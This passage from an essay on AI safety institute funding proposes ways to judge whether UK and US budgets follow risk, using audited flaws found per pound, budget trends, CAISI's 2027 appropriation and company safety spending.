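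Audited results per pound would test the returns directly. Suppose AISI spends £60 million a year and finds 30 serious flaws that developers would have missed, at £2 million each. If it finds 50 on £100 million, the additional flaws also cost £2 million each, but if it finds only 32, they cost £20 million each. Outside auditors would need to check how serious the flaws were, because an institute could otherwise improve its figures by reporting trivial ones, and to allow for changes in the number and quality of the models AISI tests.

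Changes in budgets after news coverage declines would also be informative, but only alongside other evidence. If a budget fell while tests showed AI systems becoming more dangerous, that would suggest a loss of attention. A budget that kept rising might reflect better evidence, or only that agencies and contractors had come to depend on the money. American counter-terrorism spending was still $72 billion in 2016, fifteen years after the attacks that prompted the increase, although terrorists had killed few Americans since. An increase that followed worrying test results in a year without public incidents would be much better evidence that governments respond to risk.

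The next test in the United States is CAISI's budget for the rest of fiscal 2027. If Congress provides the $27 million and NIST's accounts later show that much of it went unspent, this will suggest that a shortage of staff or projects limits what the centre can spend. If the centre spends the money well and Congress still refuses further increases, a shortage will be harder to defend as the explanation. The new Congress may also change who oversees the centre. Lau and colleagues report that the House's likely next speaker hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority, so even members who want tighter oversight may disagree about who should control it.

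Audited company accounts could test the argument about private responsibility. If companies' safety spending rises sharply after incidents while public budgets stay flat, the United States may be shifting the cost to the firms that create the danger. If company spending stays flat too, the United States is not shifting the cost to them.
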